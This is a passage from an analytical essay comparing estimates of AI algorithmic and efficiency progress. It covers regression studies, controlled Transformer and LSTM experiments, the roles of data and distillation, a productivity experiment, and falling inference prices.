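At the frontier, growth in compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The study's headline figure, that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance, is a share of each model's score, not of the change in score between models. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

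For the smallest model above 15%, compute fell, and shared progress and the developer's own techniques compensated in about equal parts. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed for 15% fell 8,000-fold instead of 50-fold. So the same regression supports both main views about AI progress, one for new capabilities and the other for old ones.

The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, and the study's value of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP rests on estimates from a website, LifeArchitect.ai. The model effect of −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 did much worse than the regression predicts for that much compute. Either an inefficient model or an overestimate of its compute could explain this. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the best model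 in the last period. Compute still contributed the most, but its contribution was about twice that of shared progress (1.5 against 0.7) instead of four times.

The slope for compute also differs by model size, at 0.47 for the larger half of the major developers' models and 1.10 for the smaller half. At the larger models' slope, the rise in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points of log-odds, or two thirds. The estimate of shared progress differs much more between the two halves. The study's coefficients imply a 51-fold gain for the larger models and a 1.7-fold gain for the smaller ones, compared with 7.5-fold for the full sample. Each half has only 61 models, so neither figure is reliable, but the gap between them shows that a single average can hide large differences between models of different sizes.

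The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because its compute figures do not cover the computation these models use while answering. It therefore mostly describes the period before reasoning training. Including the models reduces compute's share of frontier progress, though compute still has the largest share.

### How the published rates compare

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and can see results that outsiders cannot. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he guessed that efficiency was growing by a factor of about 4 a year. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Seven or eight of the small ones would give a fourfold gain. He seems to be measuring cost, and he says that new hardware has the same effect as a better method. If his figure includes hardware,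 dividing it by the roughly 1.5-fold yearly growth in chip performance per dollar leaves about 2.7, the same as the estimate for language models up to 2023.

Estimates from newer models tend to be higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They separated the effect of compute from that of time by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models in one generation share methods and data but differ in compute, so differences in their scores should reflect compute alone.

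Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that the capability of frontier models, at constant compute, rose by 0.297 points a year on their scale. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points, so the efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. The first two Llama generations gave estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, but the third gave 20, and they could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

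In their results, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year in total, so efficiency contributed a little over half. This share is far larger than in the study of 809 models, although Ho, Denain and colleagues also removed distilled models from their data. Their range implies a share anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine tenths.

The highest estimate comes from a pure fixed-capability measure, which uses no scaling law. Aaron Scher made it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the least compute that had reached each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line to the decline for each score. The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a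 weighted average.

The lines give very different rates, from about 2-fold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another, because each is based on only a few models. A critic in the post's comments blamed two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used very large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the two models do not account for most of the result. After considering other evidence, Scher expected about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

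A trend line drawn through two models can badly misestimate efficiency gains. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points gives an efficiency gain of a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year.

| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models that match AlexNet | 1.7 | none given |
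| Erdil and Besiroglu | Over 100 image models | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of 231 language models | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | about 3.5 | none given |
| Amodei | Informal guess, possibly including hardware | 4 | none given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
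| Scher | Judgement, catching up with existing models | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are not directly comparable, since some are 95% confidence intervals, some are 80% ranges of belief, and the range from Ho, Denain and colleagues combines three estimates. After the researchers updated their data, Epoch AI gave an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the 2024 language study, much wider than the original paper's.

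Part of the spread comes from differences in what people measured. The lower estimates mostly concern pretraining or older models, while the higher ones include some post-training, and Scher's also includes distillation. Efficiency may have grown faster since 2023, but comparing studies with such different designs can't establish that.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or staff. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency growth and got 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate is for inference compute and is based on prices, which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found were falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year before any adjustment for hardware. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts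 for 45% of the uncertainty in the model's answer, more than all the other inputs together.

### When developers choose their own compute

Because compute and date rise together, the regression can separate their effects only by comparing models from the same year that used different amounts of compute. But companies chose those amounts already knowing something about how good their methods were.

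Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined how a correlation between the quality of companies' methods and the amount of data they use would bias the 2024 language study. If companies with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes to data some improvements that came from methods, so the slope for data is too steep and the estimate of efficiency growth is too low. If companies with better methods use less data, because they can beat their rivals without it, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true efficiency gain of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between the amount of data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

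Both cases seem realistic. Amodei writes that companies put all their efficiency savings into training better models, which suggests that good methods and large runs go together. DeepSeek, however, came close to American models with less compute.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the language study overestimates efficiency growth. The study's estimate of the exponent for data is about 0.04, while the exponent in controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, is about 0.37. If the true exponent is nine times as large, efficiency could be growing at about a ninth of the estimated rate. Applied to the whole estimate, that would reduce the gain from 2.7 times a year to 12% a year. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead researchers, wrote for Epoch AI that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and concludes that relaxing the assumptions could change some estimates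 by close to a factor of ten.

The ninefold figure, which Whitfill presents as a first pass, probably exaggerates the problem. The language study's preferred formula sets E, the floor on the loss, to zero, which makes the exponents look smaller than in experiments that estimate a floor. This should shrink the slopes for both data and time, but it should change their ratio, which determines efficiency growth, much less. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that including a floor made little difference to their halving time. The selection problem remains, but the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 is not a reliable measure of its size.

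Comparing models within the same family, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem because the methods are the same. But the estimates then depend on a few families. The researchers had twelve models, all from Meta, and had to assume that compute improves other companies' models by the same amount.

### Errors and gaps in the records

Random errors in measuring a cause make its effect look weaker than it is. Such errors in the compute figures therefore reduce the estimated effect of compute, which raises the estimate of efficiency growth.

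The sample also contains less independent information than 809 unrelated models would. Most are fine-tuned versions of other models, and 770 come from only 211 base models. Where Mertens and colleagues had no separate figure for a version's training data, they used the figure for its base model. Many models therefore have identical compute but different scores, which may help to explain why individual model effects account for 47% of the variation in the full sample and compute for only 32%.

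Missing models can bias the results too. Scher excluded models without a good compute estimate, such as o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. If it did, including it would make the trend line for that level start lower and fall more slowly. Developers have also learned to tune their models for well-known benchmarks, so part of the measured gain may not carry over to other work.

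### Distillation as an uncounted input

A student model's compute figure usually covers only the student's own training. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^25 FLOP and then distils it into a student with 3 × 10^23 FLOP that performs equally well. The records show a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But the company used 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP in total to produce the student, slightly more than the teacher alone required, so by this measure there is no gain. If it makes ten students and divides the teacher's compute among them, each accounts for 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the gain is about 8-fold. All three results are defensible, but a dataset that lists each model's own training run can yield only the first.

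Minitron 4B, the small model in the comparison above, is an example. Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The study's compute figure for it is about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. That covers the final step but not the training of the larger model. Much of the 50-fold reduction therefore comes from leaving out compute that Nvidia had already used.

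Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, has the same effect. Microsoft is the study's most efficient major developer apart from Nvidia, getting about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers do. Its Phi models are a standard example of training on synthetic data, so some of its "secret sauce" may be compute used by other models. The regression cannot separate that compute from Microsoft's own efficiency.

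The obvious remedy is to exclude distilled models, but companies often don't disclose how they trained a model. Epoch AI thinks that even o3, a frontier reasoning model from OpenAI, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. But studies that try to exclude distilled models still find efficiency growing severalfold a year, so distillation is unlikely to explain all of the measured growth.

Better records would help account for distillation and for errors in compute figures, but they would not test the assumption that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. To test that, researchers would have to train models with the old method again on larger runs, choosing the amount of compute themselves instead of relying on the choices of the companies that produced the original data.

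## Controlled experiments on training methods and on workers

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team led by Hans Gundlach at MIT retrained old and new designs side by side. They wanted to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They set the compute of every run, so companies' choices could not bias the comparison. But their largest run used only about 10^18 FLOP, roughly 300,000 times less than GPT-3's pretraining.

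### Removing innovations one at a time

The team ran an ablation experiment on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | Keeps values inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
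| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Sets how far each parameter moves at each step | 1.67 (1.87 in an earlier version of the paper) |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | A mathematical function applied within each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the step size during training | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues measured much smaller gains than papers that introduce an innovation tend to report. They also found that later papers using the same innovation as a baseline reported much smaller gains than the original papers.

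Multiplying the separate gains also overstates the total. The team built a "retro" Transformer with four older components. Their results from replacing the components one at a time implied that the modern version should be about 3.5 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times. Developers choose components that work well together, so replacing only one also loses the benefit of that fit.

The largest change in the period was from the LSTM, the standard design for language models until about 2017, to the Transformer. An LSTM reads tokens one at a time and carries a running summary forward. Switching to the modern Transformer, with all the smaller improvements included, gave a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 (6.3 in the earlier version). The team then searched the literature for innovations they could not test. They estimated a gain of about 2 from the main one, the mixture-of-experts design,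 which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. They concluded that all the innovations together gave a gain of less than 100-fold at low compute, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

The team found most of the missing factor when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. In the earlier version's figures, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, but 26 times as much to reach 4.4. The Transformer's advantage grew in larger runs because its loss falls faster with compute.

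A small difference in exponents is enough to produce this effect. Suppose an old and a new method follow the basic scaling law with the same floor E and with these illustrative exponents:

old method: loss = E + k₁ × C^(−0.05)

new method: loss = E + k₂ × C^(−0.06)

A developer trains a model with the new method and C operations. If the old method would need C′ operations for the same loss, then:

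k₁ × C′^(−0.05) = k₂ × C^(−0.06)

Raising both sides to the power −20 and rearranging gives C′ = (k₁/k₂)^20 × C^1.2. Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C′/C = (k₁/k₂)^20 × C^0.2

The first factor is constant, but the second grows with the compute used in the run. If the developer uses a million times more compute, the gain rises by a factor of (10^6)^0.2, or about 16, even with no new ideas.

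Gundlach and colleagues measured scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM therefore grows as C^0.39, where C is compute, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The smaller improvements since 2017 hardly changed the Transformer's exponent, which was 0.089 for the retro version.

A second gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers use most of any extra compute to add parameters. In 2022, a DeepMind team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that parameters and data should grow about equally. According to a formula that Gundlach's team derived, this correction is worth a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10^20 FLOP, 7 at 10^23 and 18 at 10^24, so developers had little reason to notice the mistake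 until their runs became large.

The team extended these curves to the frontier models of 2023, added the smaller innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain since 2012, or 2.23 times a year. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gives the same total in its abstract and attributes close to 90% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent innovations. A revised text lowers the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year.

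Both totals are within a factor of seven of 22,000, but that agreement could easily be luck. When the team made the difference between the two exponents a quarter larger or smaller, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The evidence that some gains depend on scale is stronger than the evidence for how large those gains are. Scale-dependent gains would also help to explain why, in the study of 809 released models, shared progress looked much faster among large models than among small ones.

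### Is the extra gain input or efficiency?

Suppose the two methods in the example are equally good in small runs, and a developer adopts the new one and then uses a million times more compute. Measured against the old method, effective compute rises 16 million-fold. A factor of a million comes from the extra compute, but the remaining factor of 16 required both the new method and the larger run, because the new method saves nothing in small runs. Shapley values would credit the method and the extra compute with a factor of 4 each, but this is a convention for sharing credit and can't show what caused the gain.

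Whether to count the factor of 16 as compute or as efficiency depends on the question. It belongs with compute in a forecast of progress if compute stopped growing, because the factor would stop growing too. If the aim is to compare two developers with equal budgets, one of which still uses the old method, it belongs with efficiency.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, shows how much this choice matters. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, the MIT team's earlier figures give a 21,400-fold efficiency gain over LSTMs, a doubling about every 7 months. With every run held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the measured efficiency gain came from larger runs, and most of the rest came from the one-off switch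 to the Transformer.

The true dependence on scale may be stronger. The MIT team treated the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

The measured rate also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that keeps training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A decade-long efficiency trend measured against a fixed old method therefore doesn't show that anyone is still improving on current methods.

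Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this explains most of the efficiency growth in the 2024 statistical study. One commenter doubted this because the study includes many Transformers with different dates and amounts of compute, so the regression should show whether newer ones were no better at the same compute. The objection is fair, but the regression could show this cleanly only if all its models shared one scaling exponent. If the exponent rises partway through the period, fitting a formula with fixed exponents may make some of the improvement look like an effect of time.

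### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes thinks that people who quote a single rate of "algorithmic progress" are mixing up five different things:

1. **Changes to the learning algorithm**, such as network designs and optimisers. Beyond the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes guesses that these have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.
2. **Techniques for handling long texts.** Byrnes considers these important but could not put a number on them.
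3. **Optimisations for particular hardware**, such as faster code and lower-precision arithmetic.
4. **Better data**, including examples written by experts, text generated by other models, and better filtering.
5. **Changes that give models new abilities**, such as reinforcement learning, image input and tools.

The first estimate is the most open to criticism. A commenter pointed out that the MIT team had tested only six innovations, while the field had produced more than forty, and that a newer optimiser, Muon, gave a gain of about 2 times by itself. A member of the team replied that they were trying to explain progress up to mid-2023, before many of the listed innovations. Byrnes nevertheless raised the estimate from 3–5 times to 10 times.

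Gains from hardware optimisation can be counted twice. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips and has trouble connecting them, so the speed falls to 40% of peak until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers can claim a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who multiplies this by the growth in chips counts the same operations twice. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of a fourfold annual gain includes some such gains. The commenter's figures support the idea that this work mostly prevents losses. Large training runs used 30% of peak speed in one 2019 example, between 38% and 55% in two from 2024, and 39% in one from 2025.

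Another commenter argued that the fifth category can be measured as efficiency, since a small model trained with reinforcement learning can match a much larger base model. This works whenever the older method could have reached the same score with enough compute. On tasks where the older method levels off below that score, no amount of compute would let it catch up, so the efficiency gain has no definite value.

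As a check, Byrnes compared GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data. Only the total reduction was measured, and although this breakdown is consistent with it, many others would be too.

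### How much of the gain is better data?

The idea that data contributed more than algorithms comes largely from *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He proposed splitting progress into compute, algorithms and data. His main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that is far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture and training setup. Qwen3's developers used more data and matched it much more closely to the mathematics, coding and knowledge questions used to test models.

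The MIT experiments offer little evidence either way. They left unexplained a factor of about 3, the gap between 6,930 and 22,000. A commenter on an online repost of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* noted that, on a naive reading, data could have contributed at most that much. But the commenter added that both totals describe loss, and that better training data may improve performance on tasks much more than it improves loss on a fixed body of text. A researcher who worked on the experiments replied that the team had not claimed that data filled the gap.

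Millidge suggested training old and new recipes on old and new data, with compute fixed. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

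These two factors multiply to 44, but changing both together gave a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in the MIT experiments, the separate gains overlap, so the credit for each depends on which comes first:

| Order of the changes | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Data's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |

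The average is 72%. Data contributed more than the recipe in either order, but its lead was very small when the recipe was changed first. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their compute figures suggest more overlap, but the benchmark is noisy, so the overlap is uncertain too.

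Their result covers only part of what Millidge had in mind. Most of their text collections are different selections from the same archive of web pages, so the gains come from better filtering. They did not test data written by experts or generated by other models.

Anson Ho, writing in early 2026, thinks that better data and scale-dependent methods were both important, but doubts that either explains the whole gain. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains can't easily explain that, but better data can.

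### Data from paid experts

AI companies hire doctors, scientists and programmers to write questions, example answers and explanations, and they buy simulated websites and computer systems for models to practise in. According to Millidge, two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI companies. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's data-related spending is in the billions. Training compute does not include any of this spending, so its effects are counted in the residual.

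Suppose a developer spends $100 million on compute and $10 million on expert data. The next year, it spends the same on compute and $40 million on data, and gets a model that would have needed three times the compute with the old data. Its compute efficiency has tripled. But the old approach would have cost $310 million and the new one cost $140 million, so the gain per dollar is about 2.2-fold. If the same result had required $220 million of expert data, compute efficiency would still have tripled, but the total cost would have been $320 million, slightly more than with the old approach.

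Jorgenson and Griliches would have counted such data as capital, since a company pays for it once and can use it to train several models. That seems right for the experts' work, and it fits Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which treats data as an input whose supply could limit progress. A better filter for web text is more like a new technique, because others can apply it at little cost once someone has invented it.

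Synthetic data is harder to classify. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that it should count as algorithmic progress, since better algorithms produce better synthetic data. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned Go entirely from games against itself. But generating the data takes compute, which counts as an input no matter which model used it. The same commenter noted that tasks written for reinforcement learning were useless until someone invented a way to train on them. Part of the gain from expert data therefore depends on methods, so it is wrong to credit the whole gain to either the data or the methods.

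### What small runs cannot show

The MIT team trained its LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and extended the results to about 10^23, which Ho calls "heroically extrapolating". Nobody knows whether the two exponents stay the same over that range. Earlier evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study of speech models in which Transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs. Another study they cite compared several designs, including an LSTM-Transformer mixture, and found little difference.

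Old methods may also look worse than they are because nobody has tuned them for modern conditions. The loss of the team's LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9 when they switched off dropout, a standard technique from the years when training sets were small. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. If better settings for large LSTMs exist, the real gap between the two is smaller than the measured one.

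Other limits of the experiments suggest larger gains at the frontier. The team trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so they could not see the full benefit of methods designed for long texts, such as rotary encoding. Some innovations mainly stop large runs from failing, so they seem almost worthless in a small run that would have worked anyway. Patel and Han think that preventing these failures in large runs was the main contribution of better training recipes over the period they studied.

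Data filtering may instead help less as compute grows. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, whose results suggest that not filtering at all is best with enough compute. The twelvefold gain at 10^19 FLOP could therefore be much smaller in a frontier run, and the ranking of data and recipes could even reverse.

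### An experiment on professional work

Another kind of experiment tests released models instead of small ones and randomly assigns the people who use them. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks from their professions, such as revising a report or analysing the results of a trial, which took 26 minutes on average. Each person worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models that differed in release date and training compute. Experienced professionals judged the work, and Merali paid $15 for each acceptable piece and a further $15 if it was good.

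Merali found that people worked about 8% faster with a model released a year later. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time on a task. Compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, which accounts for 4.8 percentage points of the 8.3% annual reduction in time. Merali calls the remaining 3.5 points algorithmic progress and compares them to the Solow residual. Merali reports the split as 56% for compute and 44% for the residual, although the rounded percentage points above give 58% and 42%.

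This is similar to the shares from several studies of benchmarks and loss, but the data can't support such a precise split. The standard error of the compute effect is almost as large as the effect. The 95% interval for compute's share runs from below zero to well above 100%.

The method may also bias the split in either direction. Merali estimated the effect of compute without holding release date constant, so that estimate probably includes some of the benefit of newer models' better methods, which would make compute's share too high. But the estimate for compute covers only people who had AI, while the one for release date also includes people who had none, treating them as if they had used a model from November 2022. Part of the 8% may therefore be the benefit of having any AI at all, which would make the residual too high.

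The grades for written and analytical work suggest that the second problem is real. They rise with the model's release date when the sample includes people without AI. But among AI users alone, they are unrelated to the model's compute, and people with weak and strong models both averaged about 4.35 out of 7.

When the models did these tasks without human involvement, their scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute. People improved the drafts of the weakest models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, but worsened the work of the strongest, which scored between 5 and 6. A study that measured only the quality of assisted work would therefore have found no gain from compute.

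## Prices: what a fixed level of capability costs over time

AI companies usually charge by the token and publish their prices. Researchers can multiply those prices by the number of tokens a model uses on a test to get the cost of running the test, then track the lowest cost of reaching a given score from year to year. This measures output per dollar at a fixed level of capability. It covers inference only, and the developer's spending on training affects it only indirectly.

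### What the price of an answer combines

The price of one answer is the product of four quantities:

price = tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

The markup is the ratio of the seller's price to the cost of computing the answer. Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters uses 5,000 tokens to answer a question and performs 100 billion operations for each token. An H800 chip running at a quarter of its peak speed takes two seconds to do this, which costs about 0.11 cents at $2 an hour. With a markup of 2, the buyer pays 0.22 cents. A year later, a model half the size gives equally good answers, chips perform 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, and competition has cut the markup to 1.6. The price has fallen by a factor of 3.75, with the better model contributing a factor of 2, the chips 1.5, and the lower markup 1.25.

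Better training and distillation let a smaller model reach the same score, which lowers the number of operations per token. Better serving software and some changes in model design lower the cost per operation by keeping chips busy. For example, long texts used to leave chips almost idle, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a series of designs that need less memory for them.

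Cheaper chips also lower the cost per operation. Performance per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year, but unevenly. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the gain at 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of these prices include Nvidia's high margin, so they don't reflect technology alone either.

Markups change too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. We can't tell from a price cut alone whether the seller's costs or its profits fell. The same ambiguity complicated the price-based estimates for Singapore.

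### Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) calculates the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks at different times over three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall a year. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on the games and 16 to 19 on mathematics.

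Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold reduction. The 75% seems to be corrected for guessing, because Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25%, which is the average score of someone who knows three quarters of the answers and guesses the rest from four options.

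The price in the example fell about 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold. The example tracks a level of performance that was new in early 2025, and prices fall fastest when a level is new. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score drops by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it drops by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking markup. But the first model to reach a score is also likely to do so inefficiently, which would also make prices fall faster at first.

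A reader of their article objected that prices may be falling because investors are covering AI companies' losses. Subsidies could explain the trend only if they grew, since a constant subsidy lowers every year's price by the same proportion. If a company charged its full costs one year and half of them the next, the subsidy would account for a factor of 2 out of the 13.

When developers tune models for well-known tests, the price of reaching a given score falls faster than the price of the ability the test is meant to measure. Epoch AI's full report discusses this "benchmark-maxxing", according to the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

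Other fixed-capability estimates vary widely. An earlier one from Epoch AI, which priced tokens instead of whole answers, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* fitted lines to one set of coding results in three ways and got halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, or falls of about 31-fold, 370-fold and 3,200-fold a year. Roodman and Bye's longer series and five benchmarks make their estimate much steadier, though their data begin only in 2023.

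### Removing competition and cheaper chips

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the part of the price fall that comes from efficiency. They collected old price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model had used on a benchmark. They then fitted this equation:

log(price of running the benchmark) = constant + b × log-odds of score + c × time

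The coefficient c gives the rate at which price changes for models with the same score. The main estimates use only "best-value" models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

To limit the effect of competition, they estimated the trend separately for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same open model, so none can charge much more than its computing costs. Finally, they divided the result by the fall in hardware prices, which they estimated at 30% a year, or a factor of 1.43.

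| Annual price reduction | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Best-value open models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Best-value open models, hardware removed | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All open models, hardware removed | 0.85 | 1.9 |

Their estimate that efficiency improves about 3-fold a year comes from the third row. The 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. The estimate also depends on selecting the best-value models, since efficiency on the science test appears to have fallen slightly when all open models are included. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many developers aim for speed or other abilities instead of scoring well on these tests at low cost. That is a good reason to use the selected models to measure the best available technology, but it also means the threefold rate doesn't describe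 the average open model well.

The two benchmarks also give different evidence about competition. Prices fell 2.5 times as fast for all best-value models as for open ones on mathematics, but only 1.15 times as fast on science. A company charges the same price per token for both subjects, so a falling markup should affect both about equally. The difference may be noise, because the samples are small and contain different models, and the intervals overlap. Closed models may also have improved faster at mathematics.

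The hardware adjustment may be too small. Chips bought in 2025 had 91% better performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, although sellers also kept using older chips. Inference depends on memory and connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The ratio between these growth rates, 1.8, is a hardware gain that a count of operations misses. If the same gain also applied in 2024 and 2025, it would reduce the threefold efficiency gain to a little under twofold.

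A threefold gain in inference efficiency can accompany a much larger gain in training efficiency, or none. Developers who follow the Chinchilla recommendation increase parameters and data in equal proportion, so training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. If better methods cut the training compute for a given score by a factor of 3, the model's size and the compute it needs per token fall by a factor of only √3, or about 1.7. A threefold cut in compute per token would require a ninefold gain in training efficiency. Alternatively, a developer could train a smaller model on more data than the recommendation implies. The price of the score can then fall without any gain in training efficiency, although training takes more compute.

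### Why 13 and 3 need not conflict

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold price fall reflects every cause of lower prices, while the 3-fold gain excludes cheaper chips and, as far as possible, shrinking markups. Multiplying the 3-fold gain by 1.5 to account for cheaper chips gives 4.5, which leaves a factor of about 2.9 (13 ÷ 4.5) to explain.

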